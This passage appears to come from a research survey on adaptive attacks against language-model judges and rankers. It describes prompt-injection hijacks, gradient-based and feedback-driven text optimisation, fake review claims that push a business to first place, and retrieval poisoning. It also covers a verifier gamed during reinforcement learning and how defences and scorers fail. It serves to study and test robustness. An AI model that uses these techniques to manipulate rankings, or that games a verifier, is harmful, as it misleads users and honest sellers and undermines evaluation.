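General-Verifier had looked safe because none of the strings in the static test fooled it on MATH. When it supplied the reward, all five training runs collapsed, and about half of the policy's outputs were wrong answers that it accepted. If a response broke off before reaching an answer, General-Verifier sometimes made up an answer in its own reasoning and then approved it. The static test had not exposed this flaw, although Zhao and colleagues' result with a blank space had hinted at it. A developer who chose between the two judges on the static results in *AdvJudge-Zero* would have rejected Omni-Judge and trained with General-Verifier.

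## How do adaptive attacks affect AI rankers?

Attackers who use feedback to search for better text often move a document further up a ranking than those who submit a fixed text. The measured gain in success rate ranges from a few percentage points to several times the fixed attack's rate. Almost all of this evidence comes from tests with a single attacker and an undefended ranker.

### Four ways to rank with a language model

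Search systems usually have a fast retriever that picks perhaps 100 documents from a large collection and a slower model, the reranker, that puts them in order. As described earlier, a language model can rerank documents by scoring each one separately (pointwise), comparing two at a time (pairwise) or ordering the whole list at once (listwise). Pairwise ranking needs many comparisons to order a long list. In a fourth method, setwise ranking, the model picks the most relevant document from a small set, such as four, and a sorting algorithm repeats this until it has the top results.

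A judge can mark an essay without seeing any other essay, but a document's rank always depends on its competitors. If document $i$ has score $s_i$, its rank is

$$r_i = 1 + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[s_j > s_i]$$

An attack that succeeds against weak competitors can fail against strong ones, and a seller may not know which competitors it will be ranked against.

The retriever must also select a document before that document can fool the reranker. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, planted malicious instructions in 11 document collections and found that ordinary queries never retrieved them. Adding a short prefix optimised for one query got the text retrieved almost every time. A seller's listing is more likely to be retrieved because it already describes the product, but shoppers may search for that product in dozens of ways, and one text may have to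 work for all of them.

### Two fixed injections

*The Ranking Blind Spot* (Qian, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested two short injections that need no access to the ranker. Both put a marker in the document. "Objective hijacking" gives the model the new task of finding the passage with the marker. "Criteria hijacking" keeps the ranking task but tells the model to treat the marked passage as the most relevant.

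Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* and got similar results in most settings. They added each injection to a document the model had not ranked first and counted how often that document then came first. The table shows their success rates for six of the eight models on a set of web-search queries.

| Ranker | Objective hijacking, pairwise | Criteria hijacking, pairwise | Criteria hijacking, setwise | Criteria hijacking, listwise |
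|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% | 70.6% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7% | 8.0% | 83.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9% | 95.4% | 96.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.1% | 71.0% | 90.5% | 99.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

Larger models were generally more vulnerable, with some exceptions. Criteria hijacking succeeded 75% of the time in pairwise comparisons against the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. The other injection almost always succeeded against Qwen3-1.7B, but a tester who tried only criteria hijacking in pairwise comparisons would have called that model robust.

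Yin and colleagues also measured the damage to search results using nDCG@10, a score, usually between 0 and 1, that rises when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. A keyword search supplied 100 documents per query, and the language model reranked them setwise. When every irrelevant document ended with an objective hijacking attack, Llama-3.3-70B's score fell from 0.73 to 0.07. The keyword search alone scored 0.51, so users would have been better off without the reranker. This is a worst case, since a real seller controls only a few of the documents.

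Scores for Flan-T5, an older family of models with a different architecture, hardly changed. The 3-billion-parameter version scored 0.695 without an attack and 0.691 with the same injection. Gemma-3-1B also looked unaffected, but only because its ranking was already poor, with a score of 0.23.

Flan-T5's resistance is promising but unproven, because both injections are fixed texts that Qian and colleagues had tested on other kinds of model. Llama-3-70B looked similarly resistant to Zheng and colleagues' fixed text until they added a search to the attack. Neither ranking study tested a defence or an attack tailored to Flan-T5.

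### Choosing one token at a time

Some attackers optimise the added text using the ranker's weights. Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, build a 30-token text from left to right. For each candidate token $x$, they calculate two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}(x) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t}) \qquad\quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{read}}(x) = -\log p(x \mid c)$$

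Here $c$ is the product description plus the attack text so far, and $y_1,\dots,y_m$ are the tokens of the product's name. The first loss is low when the ranker is likely to begin its answer with that product. The second is low when the token reads naturally after the existing text.

The search program first uses gradients to estimate roughly how useful each token in the vocabulary would be, and keeps the best 512. It then calculates the exact losses for each of these and chooses one at random, favouring those with the lowest combined loss. It repeats both steps until the choice settles, then moves to the next position.

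The weight on readability changes from one position to the next:

$$w_{\text{read}} = \beta\,\frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max}}$$

The entropy $H$ is low when the next word is easy to predict. An odd word would stand out in that case, so the search gives more weight to readability. It can concentrate on the ranking when many words would fit.

Xing and colleagues shuffled the products in each list, so a product would average about position 5.5 by chance. The attack brought that average to between 2.4 and 5.3, depending on the model and product type. They checked the text for unusual wording and promotional terms, but did not test the attack against a working defence.

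### StealthRank

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *StealthRank*, also use the ranker's weights, but they adjust the whole text at once. They start with a draft from a language model and represent it as a table of scores $\tilde y$ for every possible token at every position. They then try to lower a total "energy":

$$E = \lambda_1 E_{\text{rank}} + \lambda_2 E_{\text{fluency}} + \lambda_3 E_{\text{words}}$$

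The three terms favour a high rank, natural wording and the absence of giveaway phrases such as "top choice". Each of 2,000 steps follows the gradient and adds random noise $\epsilon$, which shrinks over time and helps the search escape poor solutions:

$$\tilde y \leftarrow \tilde y - \eta\,\nabla E(\tilde y) + \epsilon$$

Finally, the program converts the scores into ordinary text. In lists of ten products, the promoted product's average position was between 1.5 and 2.5 on four open models. Tang and colleagues measured stealth by perplexity and a list of banned words, but did not test it against a deployed defence. On Llama-3.1-8B, 43% of the texts for these lists still contained a banned word.

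StealthRank did much worse in other researchers' tests. Xing and colleagues measured average positions of 4.3 to 7.3 on products from the same collection, often worse than chance.

### The same attacks under a common test

Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Bench*, compared 15 ways of promoting a document, using the same products and ranking prompt for each. They measured the gain as a share of the largest possible move in a list of $L$ items:

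$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{before}} - r_{\text{after}}}{L-1}$$

The study used both test scripts to score texts that StealthRank's own code had produced. The average gain was 0.25 with StealthRank's script, or about two places in a list of ten, and 0.05 with the common script, or less than half a place. The scripts differed in wording, formatting and how they handled product order, and the study did not separate the effects of these differences.

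Attackers who optimise on their own prompt may therefore do poorly when they do not know the ranker's real prompt. In the main comparison, the three attacks that used the ranker's weights gained at most 0.031. Asking a language model to improve the whole description, without access to the ranker, gained 0.125.

The clearest comparison of attacks with and without feedback uses the same small model to write both. When the model wrote one persuasive addition without feedback, 7% of products moved into first place. In TAP, the tree search mentioned earlier, the model proposed several additions, tested them on the ranker and developed the best ones further. This moved 24% of products into first place, using about 74 rankings per product. The increase reflects the combined effect of feedback, repeated tries and keeping the best result.

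Nimase and colleagues gave every document directly to the ranker. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a retriever has to find the altered document first. They attacked Amazon listings that ranked tenth before the attack. The next table averages results across a keyword retriever and one that compares meanings. In the CORE attack, a language model adds a review or a chain of reasoning and revises it for up to five rounds.

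| Attack | Average position if retrieval is guaranteed | Documents retrieved | Average position with real retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed criteria hijacking | 3.8 | 59% | 10.7 |
| CORE, added review | 4.1 | 92% | 5.1 |
| CORE, added reasoning | 4.4 | 95% | 4.4 |
| TAP | 4.6 | 88% | 6.8 |
| StealthRank | 9.3 | 77% | 10.3 |
| Xing and colleagues' attack | 9.3 | 77% | 10.4 |

When the product was guaranteed to be retrieved, the fixed injection looked like the strongest attack. With real retrieval, it left the product ranked lower than before the attack, because the added instructions made the listing a worse match for the query. The texts revised with feedback lost much less of their effect, probably because they were still about the product.

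### Revising a web page with feedback

*SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (Caville, Kayser et al., 2026) tested feedback-driven editing on two commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models read web pages and recommended restaurants, hotels or tours. The attacker could edit one page and read the resulting recommendations, but could not see the models' weights or probabilities.

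Each trial uses one of 23 techniques, such as adding a ranked list or hiding a claim in an image description. An attacker model edits a saved copy of the page, the target model answers the query, and a third model reports the business's position. The attacker uses this feedback to propose a new set of edits to the original page. It stops when the business reaches first place or after 20 rounds.

In the four runs that covered every technique, the business reached first place in the first round in 6.5% of trials and within 20 rounds in 43.5%. Four more runs tried eight of the more successful techniques on new queries, which brought the overall success rate to 50%. The businesses never came first in 160 answers based on the unedited pages, so ordinary variation does not explain these successes. When the researchers replayed the winning edits in new sessions, the business came first 80.5% of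 the time.

In one trial, the attacker tried to promote a tour operator that Sonnet 5 had left out of its top three. General praise earned the operator only an honourable mention. In round 7, the attacker invented a review-site ranking and review count, copying the style of the evidence that had persuaded the model to recommend competitors. The operator rose to second. When the attacker repeated the claim across many more links, the operator dropped out of the top three again. The attacker then returned to the round-7 edits, and the operator reached first place in round 9.

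False claims worked better than instructions to the model. When the attacker added visible text, the average gain was 0.96 for claims and 0.21 for instructions. Filters that look only for instructions would therefore miss many of the stronger attacks.

The experiment did not test a defence, and it always gave the model the edited page, so the retriever did not have to find it. Caville and colleagues also say they cannot separate the effect of feedback from the effect of repeated tries. A comparison with 20 independent edits per trial would help separate the two.

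### Adapting to a reranking defence

*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) compares similar attacks that do and do not adapt to a defence. The attacker plants one document for each query so that a system answering questions from retrieved passages will repeat a false answer. The attack first uses the retriever's gradients to change several words at a time in a relevant passage so that it stays close to the query. A language model then adds a sentence containing the false answer.

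The defence is a small reranker that reads the query and each document together. To adapt, the attacker adds the reranker's score to the search objective:

$$\lambda_1 s_{\text{retriever}} + \lambda_2 s_{\text{reranker}} - \lambda_3 \max(0,\ \text{PPL} - 50)$$

The last term penalises text with a perplexity (PPL) above 50. The table shows how often the planted document reached the top ten. Without a defence, it did so 84.6% of the time.

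| Defence | Original attack | Adapted attack | Optimisation time per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | 73.2% | 79.4% | 15 minutes, then 42 |
| Keyword search and reranker | 67.3% | 71.6% | 15 minutes, then 51 |

The adapted attack regained 6.2 percentage points, just over half of what the attack had lost to the reranker, using nearly three times the computation. This gain is smaller than many of the differences in earlier sections, but with 3,452 test queries it is too large to be chance.

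The gap is small partly because the original attack was already strong. It had searched for text that the retriever would rank highly, and rerankers also score relevance. The experiment therefore measures how much knowing about the reranker helps an attacker, not how a full search compares with copied text. It also tests only one adaptive method against one small reranker. Two larger rerankers reduced the original attack's success to about 68–69%, but the study did not adapt the attack to them.

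### Defences that look for manipulation

There is very little evidence on defended rankers. The reranker in *SilentRetrieval* judges relevance and was not designed to catch attackers. Researchers have mostly tested defences that look for manipulation against attackers who did not know about them.

*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to score each listing for five kinds of persuasion, including appeals to authority and attacks on competitors, and moves suspicious listings to the bottom. It blocked 449 of the 467 CORE attacks that had lifted a product or web page into the top three, and flagged 1.2% of honest texts. The CORE attacks used feedback from the ranker, but their search did not account for the defence.

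Some simpler tests suggest how an informed attacker might respond. To avoid detection, Yu and colleagues cut attack texts until the listings were no longer than honest ones. The shortened listings reached the top three in 17.5% to 19% of cases, compared with 51% for the full texts. With the defence in place, they still did so in 15% to 19% of cases. The researchers leave a full test, with an attacker who knows how the scoring works, to future work.

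Nimase and colleagues also tested a language-model filter, set to flag 6% of honest descriptions. TAP attacks written by a larger model kept about three-quarters of their gain after filtering. None of the attackers had optimised against the filter, so this result may understate the risk.

In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, a detector trained on a small set of attacks had an F1 score of 97.3%, a measure that accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms. Like PIGuard, it may do worse once attackers rewrite their texts to evade it.

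### Several sellers at once

A test with one attacker keeps every competitor's text unchanged. In a real market, other sellers can use the same method.

In an invented example, a pointwise ranker scores five listings, and an attack adds 2 points to any listing that uses it. Seller D wants first place.

| Seller | Honest score | Only D attacks | B, C and D attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 (1st) | 8.0 (2nd) | 8.0 (4th) |
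| B | 7.6 (2nd) | 7.6 (3rd) | 9.6 (1st) |
| C | 7.2 (3rd) | 7.2 (4th) | 9.2 (2nd) |
| D | 6.4 (4th) | **8.4 (1st)** | **8.4 (3rd)** |
| E | 5.0 (5th) | 5.0 (5th) | 5.0 (5th) |

D's attack adds 2 points in both cases, but D ranks first when it attacks alone and third when B and C attack too. If all five sellers attacked, every score would rise by 2 and the order would be the same as with no attacks.

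A tester who attacked for B, C and D in separate runs would record three successes out of three, because the competitors in each run would be honest. When all three attack together, only one can come first. If $m$ sellers compete for first place, at most $1/m$ of them can succeed.

Single-attacker tests can also understate the harm to honest sellers and users. Seller A, who has the best honest listing, falls only to second place when D attacks alone, but to fourth when three sellers attack. If the page shows three results, users no longer see the best product.

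Real rankers are less predictable than this example. In a listwise prompt, two documents may each contain an instruction to rank that document first, and the model can't follow both. Adaptive sellers could also keep revising their texts as competitors revise theirs, so a winning text might not work for long.

Few studies include competition among sellers. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) varies how many documents use methods for promoting content in AI search. It finds that the overall gains shrink as more documents use them, and calls the problem "congested and zero-sum". However, it tests content rewriting rather than prompt injection, and most of the methods had little effect even without competition. Yin and colleagues' replication put injections in many documents at once, but measured the damage to search results rather than which attacker won. Neither experiment shows what happens when several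 sellers keep adapting to one another, or when they face a defended ranker.

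## How can an adaptive test still give a wrong answer?

An adaptive test overstates an evaluator's weakness if it counts failed attacks as successes, or counts it as manipulation when the evaluator rightly favours better content. It understates the weakness if the attack is badly set up, or if a defence stops attacks by making the evaluator's verdicts on ordinary inputs worse and nobody checks those verdicts. Small samples and inconsistent definitions of success can cause errors in either direction.

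### When another model decides whether an attack succeeded

Software can read a judge's mark directly, but someone still has to decide whether it was wrong. Researchers often give this task to a second model, the scorer, which also makes mistakes. Most evidence about scorers comes from chatbot tests, where the scorer decides whether an attack produced something harmful.

Suppose a share $\alpha$ of attacks really succeed. The scorer's false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes, and its false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of successful attacks that it misses. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that the test will then report, on average,

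$$\text{measured rate} = \alpha(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{FPR}$$

In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and the scorer has an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%. It counts 40 of the 50 real successes and 95 of the 950 failures, so the test reports 13.5% instead of 5%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recover the true rate with a formula from 1978:

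$$\alpha = \frac{\text{measured rate} - \text{FPR}}{1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}} = \frac{0.135 - 0.10}{0.70} = 0.05$$

The same scorer would understate a high success rate. If 800 of the 1,000 attacks succeeded, it would count 640 of them as successes, along with 20 of the failed attacks, for a measured rate of 66%. Its errors therefore make robust systems look weaker and weak systems look stronger.

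The correction is only as accurate as the error rates, which people have to estimate by labelling examples. With 100 labelled failures and 100 labelled successes, the corrected 5% would have a margin of error of more than 8 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the FPR, because most attacks failed. Labelling 1,000 failures instead of 100 would halve the margin.

The correction can also make a comparison worse. Its denominator is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that guesses, so a weak scorer magnifies any error in the estimated rates. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two models grade other models' answers to exam questions. The denominator was between 0.40 and 0.67 for mathematics but between 0.09 and 0.53 for biology, where both graders were much better at marking one model's answers than the other's. Applying the same correction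 to both graded models in biology put the wrong one ahead with high confidence.

A scorer that is equally accurate on two systems can still make one look easier to attack than the other. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on both systems, and the scorer is 80% accurate on both. But it tends to miss successful attacks on one system and to count failed attacks as successes on the other, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%.

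### How accurate are scorers under attack?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested scorers on 100 harmful requests, five kinds of attack and four open models. A scorer called StrongREJECT first picked out responses that it considered harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these, and only 1,437 (22%) were harmful. (The paper's text gives the two percentages the wrong way round.)

The researchers then tried four other scorers on 2,746 of the labelled responses. Half of these were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the scorers did only slightly better on average. Accuracy varied with the combination of attack and model. When the attacker repeated the plain request, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate on responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% on those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

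Another scorer, JailJudge, had a 64% chance of rating a random harmful response above a random harmless one among Llama's responses to GCG. The chance was 48%, slightly worse than guessing, for a version of GCG that uses a scorer's feedback to guide its search.

These figures probably understate the scorers' accuracy across all the responses an attack produces, because people labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had already scored as successful attacks. This left out most of the plain refusals, which any scorer would get right.

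In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran GCG on two Llama models and applied eight scorers to all 1,040 responses, including the easy cases. All eight scorers agreed on 928 responses, but real successes were so rare that the other 112 could change the result. The success rates were 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3 by one person's labels, while the scorers' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

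Two scorers rated different models as weaker. The HarmBench classifier gave attacks a higher success rate on Llama-2 (4.4%) than on Llama-3 (1.9%), mainly because it missed fake news and fake reviews from Llama-3. OpenAI's moderation system gave 3.5% for Llama-2 and 7.7% for Llama-3, but it had flagged many of Llama-3's refusals, mostly to requests for help making bombs or other weapons.

Some apparent errors are disagreements about what counts as success. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions would not work. Wan and colleagues did the same for weapons and hacking, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm. The measured success rate also depends on the pass mark. One of their scorers rated harm from 1 to 5, and the rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or higher counted as success, but 1.3% if only a 5 did.

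Scorers can misjudge very short outputs, which many evaluators produce. According to *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026), language models used as scorers often mistook ordinary one-word answers such as "yes" for signs of a successful attack. Simple text searches counted an attack as successful when words from it appeared in the answer by chance.

### More tries produce more false successes

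Many tests count an attack as successful if the scorer flags any of its attempts, so each extra try adds another chance of a false positive. Even if the target never fails, a scorer with a false-positive rate of 0.1% has a 63% chance of recording a success within 1,000 independent tries and a more than 99.9% chance within 10,000. At 10,000 tries, the test would report that almost every attack on a perfectly robust system succeeded.

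*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested Best-of-N, an attack that repeats a request with random changes to its characters, using up to 10,000 tries. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks. The researchers then multiplied each attack's success rate by the scorer's precision for that attack, which is the share of flagged responses that were actually harmful. After this correction, Best-of-N ranked last.

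That correction is rough. Suppose 20% of flagged responses are harmful. An item with one flagged response has a 20% chance of being a real success, but an item with ten has an 89% chance if the scorer's errors are independent. Multiplying by 20% in both cases would understate the second item's chance. The study therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses for each item.

Adding more scorers may not help much. In the same study, scorers sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. When all the others misjudged a response, the remaining scorer was also much less accurate than usual.

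Inflated success rates can still rank attacks correctly. In the human evaluation for *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), automated scorers overstated success by up to 213%, but the strongest attack still ranked first.

### When the attack improves the content

Feedback-driven attacks often rewrite the content, so some of the rise in the judge's mark may be deserved. Li and colleagues allow for this in their testing framework, RobustJudge, with a version of the inflation formula given earlier. They divide the change in the judge's mark by ten and subtract the change in a separate quality score, which runs from 0 to 1. If the mark rises from 4 to 7 and the quality score from 0.50 to 0.60, the inflation is $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$, or two marks.

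The quality scores come from programs that compare the submission with a reference answer. BLEURT, used for translations and summaries, ranked 200 outputs much as people did, with a correlation of 0.868. CodeBLEU, used for computer code, was less reliable. Its score fell in 44 of the 53 cases where people found that an attack had made the code worse, and it changed in 26 of the 113 cases where the main code and its quality stayed the same.

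Small errors like these matter because Li and colleagues count any positive inflation as a success. Suppose an attacker adds an instruction to a bad translation, but the judge ignores it and still gives 4 out of 10. The extra words make the text less like the reference, so its quality score falls from 0.62 to 0.60. Inflation is 0.02, and the attack counts as a success even though the judge's mark didn't change. Cases like this may partly explain why attacks on GPT-5 succeeded so often but inflated its marks so little.

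The correction also treats a 0.1 change in the quality score as worth exactly one mark. BLEURT's correlation with human ratings shows that it ranks texts well, but the two scales may still not match.

Mathematics avoids much of this difficulty. The tester compares the final answer with the known one, and adding praise to a wrong answer cannot make it right. If the judge then accepts it, the attack has fooled the judge. (This check ignores the reasoning, so a lucky guess counts as correct.)

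Essays have no answer key, and two good teachers may mark the same one differently. Suppose teachers' marks for the same essay vary with a standard deviation of 1. If one teacher marks the original and another marks the rewritten version, the difference has a standard deviation of about 1.4, which is too noisy to show whether a single essay improved by a point. Averaging over 100 essays reduces the standard error to 0.14. The tester can therefore measure average inflation quite well, but cannot reliably tell which essays the judge overmarked, or how many.

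### When a weak attack flatters the defence

A badly configured attack can lose much of its strength without producing an error message. In the position paper *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B with several setups that a careful researcher might choose.

| Setup | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face's formatting for the conversation | 85% |
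| Meta's formatting | 77% |
| Meta's formatting, with the model compressed to 8-bit numbers | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

In another of their tests, mishandling an invisible space character cut GCG's success by 28%. Setup errors can also make a system look easier to attack than it is. Beyer and colleagues found that widely used attack software often failed to exclude special formatting tokens, so some of the attacks it produced would be impossible in practice.

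A test can also give the attacker too narrow a goal. The developers of StruQ and SecAlign, which train a model to ignore injected instructions, tested these defences mainly with a single instruction to print a fixed phrase. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) instead used seven kinds of injected task, such as detecting spam and correcting grammar. They then adapted GCG by adding tokens that resemble the special markers the defences use to separate instructions from data. The scores below, from 0 to 1, show how well the model performed the attacker's task.

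| Defence | Reported by its developers | GCG with varied tasks | Adapted GCG with varied tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | 0.04 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

Most of the difference for StruQ appeared before the attack was defence-aware. The new results come from only 50 examples, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

Adapting an attack can also weaken it. When Jia and colleagues made the same change to a handwritten attack, its score against the undefended model fell from 0.52 to 0.31. They suggest that the longer text was harder for the model to process.

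Even a well-configured search may miss an attack that would succeed. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) attacked defences that rely on extra training. It used copies of the model saved during that training as intermediate targets before attacking the finished model. With established searches such as GCG, this raised success rates from near zero to as high as 96%. The earlier searches had missed existing weaknesses, as happened with gradient masking in image classifiers.

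A test can also miss a weakness because of which submissions are attacked. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) put injections only in wrong answers. With the injections, the accuracy of one judge, Claude Haiku, rose from 74.6% to 88.1%, apparently because it treated them as evidence against the answer. This is a good result if only cheats add such text, but a judge that rejected every answer containing an injection would do just as well. The test could not show whether the judge would also reject correct answers that contained one.

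### When a defence spoils normal judgement

An adaptive test that measures only attack success can make a poor defence look good, because even a filter that rejects every submission stops every attack. In Li and colleagues' tests, a word-splitting defence called re-tokenisation cut attack success to 16.79% but retained only 29.67% of the judge's normal behaviour, or benign utility.

Li and colleagues also average the remaining attack success and the utility lost into one score, where lower is better. The best defence, a language model that looks for attacks, scored 30.33%. Having no defence would score slightly better, at 29.87%, because attacks succeed 59.73% of the time but no utility is lost.

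This average gives both problems equal weight, even when attacks are rare. The detector let through only two-thirds of honest submissions and lowered attack success by 32 percentage points. If 50 of 1,000 submissions were attacks, it would stop about 16 of them from succeeding and reject about 317 honest submissions.

Some common measures hide this kind of damage. Developers often report a detector's AUC, the probability that it gives a random attack a higher suspicion score than a random clean text. Jia and colleagues measured a high AUC of 0.92 for PromptGuard, but at its actual threshold, it flagged 89% of clean texts while missing no attacks. Another detector, Attention Tracker, had an AUC that rounded to a perfect 1.00 on one benchmark but missed 69% of attacks.

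The StruQ and SecAlign papers reported that their defences did little harm to normal performance. They compared the defended and undefended models each with an older third model, and both did about equally well. When Jia and colleagues compared the defended models directly with the undefended one, StruQ's answers won only 22% of the time and SecAlign's 36%. Scores on ordinary language tasks fell from 0.65 to 0.54 and 0.48.

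### Small samples and results that don't compare

Beyer and colleagues calculate that if 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 41.7% to 58.3%. Many studies use fewer items. The position paper lists tests with 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts. With 40 prompts and a 50% success rate, the interval would run from about 34% to 66%.

Researchers often choose test items from a larger set to save money, focus on hard cases or remove poor items, and many do not explain how they chose. If the chosen items are unusually hard to attack, the system will look safer than it is. A confidence interval does not account for this bias, because it describes only new items chosen in the same way.

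Beyer and colleagues accept that small tests are useful, since they are cheaper and faster, and 50 items are enough to show that an attack usually works. Small tests are much less useful for detecting small differences between attacks. Even with 150 items per attack, the difference between success rates of 50% and 60% could easily be due to chance.

Many researchers also do not verify the attack successes they report. Of the 76 papers on attacking language models that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only 13 used human annotation. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 examples by hand for every new attack or defence. Checking only recorded successes, though, will reveal false positives but not the successful attacks that the scorer missed.

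Results from different papers may not measure the same thing. Beyer and colleagues applied two popular scorers to more than five million responses and found that measured success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models. Wan and colleagues found that 23 of the papers they reviewed gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own.

Papers also count tries differently. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one attack succeeded 89% of the time and GCG 31%. The comparison scored the first attack on the best of 392 tries per request, but scored GCG on one response from its final text. An attack that works on 1% of tries would succeed 98% of the time if scored on the best of 392.

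Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama-2-7B without using any attack. They sampled 50 responses to each request, with settings that made the output very random, and recorded at least one success on 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attacks had reached 88% on the same model, also with about 50 tries but with a different scorer. Some of the requests were not harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, so a helpful answer could count as a successful attack.

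## What should a credible robustness test require?

A credible test specifies the evaluator, the attacker and the harm, then reports how often the strongest attack that testers found causes that harm at each budget. The table lists eight steps in the order a tester would take them. Some are supported by experiments in which skipping the step gave a wrong answer. Others are proposals that follow from how evaluators work but still need testing.

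| Step | What goes wrong without it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the whole evaluator | The result describes a different prompt, parser or model version | Experiments |
| 2. State the threat model and the harm | Readers cannot tell what a success means | Experiments for the harm, long practice in security for the threat model |
| 3. Measure normal accuracy | A filter that rejects everything looks perfect | Experiments |
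| 4. Run a ladder of attackers | A weak search makes the evaluator look strong | Experiments for the kinds of attacker, a proposal for their order |
| 5. Attack an undefended version | A faulty attack makes the defence look strong | Experiments |
| 6. Confirm each success | Lucky verdicts and real improvements count as attacks | Experiments for the checks, a proposal for the number of fresh runs |
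| 7. Report success at each budget, with intervals | A single figure hides how fast the risk grows | Experiments |
| 8. Hold back some material, release the rest and retest | Developers fit the evaluator to the test | Experiments for retesting, a proposal for what to release |

### The evaluator, the harm and normal accuracy

The evaluator is everything between the submission and the recorded verdict. That includes the software that extracts the text, the model and its version, the prompt, the sampling settings, the parser that turns the model's reply into a mark, and any rule for averaging or voting. It also includes the defence and whatever the operator does after an alarm. Testers should write all of this down and leave it unchanged until the test ends. Li and colleagues found that changing the prompt alone can make a judge far easier to fool.

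An attack can exploit the parser even when the judge marks an essay correctly. Suppose the parser takes the first number after the word "Score" in the judge's reply. An essay could lead the judge to quote a line with a false score before giving its own, and the parser would record the false one. So testers should insert attacks where real submissions enter the system and read the verdict where the operator does.

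Testers should define the harm before running any attack. For a school, the harm might be an AI judge passing an essay that two examiners would fail. Testers should report a rise of one mark separately, because it is a different outcome. They also need a threat model for each kind of attacker the evaluator faces. Each threat model should distinguish practice queries from real submissions, because this affects which successes count.

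A credible test should also measure normal accuracy on honest submissions, with and without the defence. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, retraining a detector on the benchmark's own attack pages cut successful attacks from about 90% to zero, but it also raised false alarms on harmless pop-ups from 1.1% to 38.9% for one type of web agent and to 76.7% for another. The honest submissions should therefore include some that resemble attacks, such as a paper about prompt injection or an essay that addresses its examiner.

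### A ladder of attackers

Testers can start with cheap attackers and move up to stronger ones:

1. A static list of the strongest known attacks.
2. A generic search that sees the evaluator's output but knows nothing about the defence.
3. A defence-aware search tuned to this evaluator, with a description of the defence and any alarms it raises.
4. Skilled people or AI agents, with full details of the defence, time to experiment and a reward for success.

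Each attacker should start from the best attacks already found, and an item should count as broken if any attack so far has broken it. Otherwise the evaluator can look safer against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one, as when Li and colleagues' fixed template beat every search. All queries used so far should count towards the budget.

The increase in broken items at each stage is informative. If generic search breaks many more items than the static list, feedback is probably the main danger, and the operator might limit how often people can see their marks. If attackers break many more items once they know the defence, the defence depends on secrecy. If people break items that every search missed, the automated results were too optimistic.

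In late 2025, people still found attacks that automated search missed, and Nasr and colleagues advise companies to give human testers the details of every defence. AI agents can do some of this work, but Jain and colleagues found that some models attack far better than others. Testers should therefore use a leading current model and name it.

Several 2026 tests of defences for AI agents cover parts of this ladder. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that limits an agent's actions according to the user's request and the agent's record on similar tasks. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested one that replays each step with the commands in outside text weakened, and blocks any action the agent doesn't repeat. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, which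 checks each action against a list of permissions. The web-agent benchmark's most striking result was for SnapGuard, a detector that inspects screenshots.

| Test | How the attacker adapted | Budget per item | Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Search tuned to RATION | 200 runs of the agent | RATION | 6.4% | 15.7% |
| He and colleagues | Separate search for each defence | 200 attempts | AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% |
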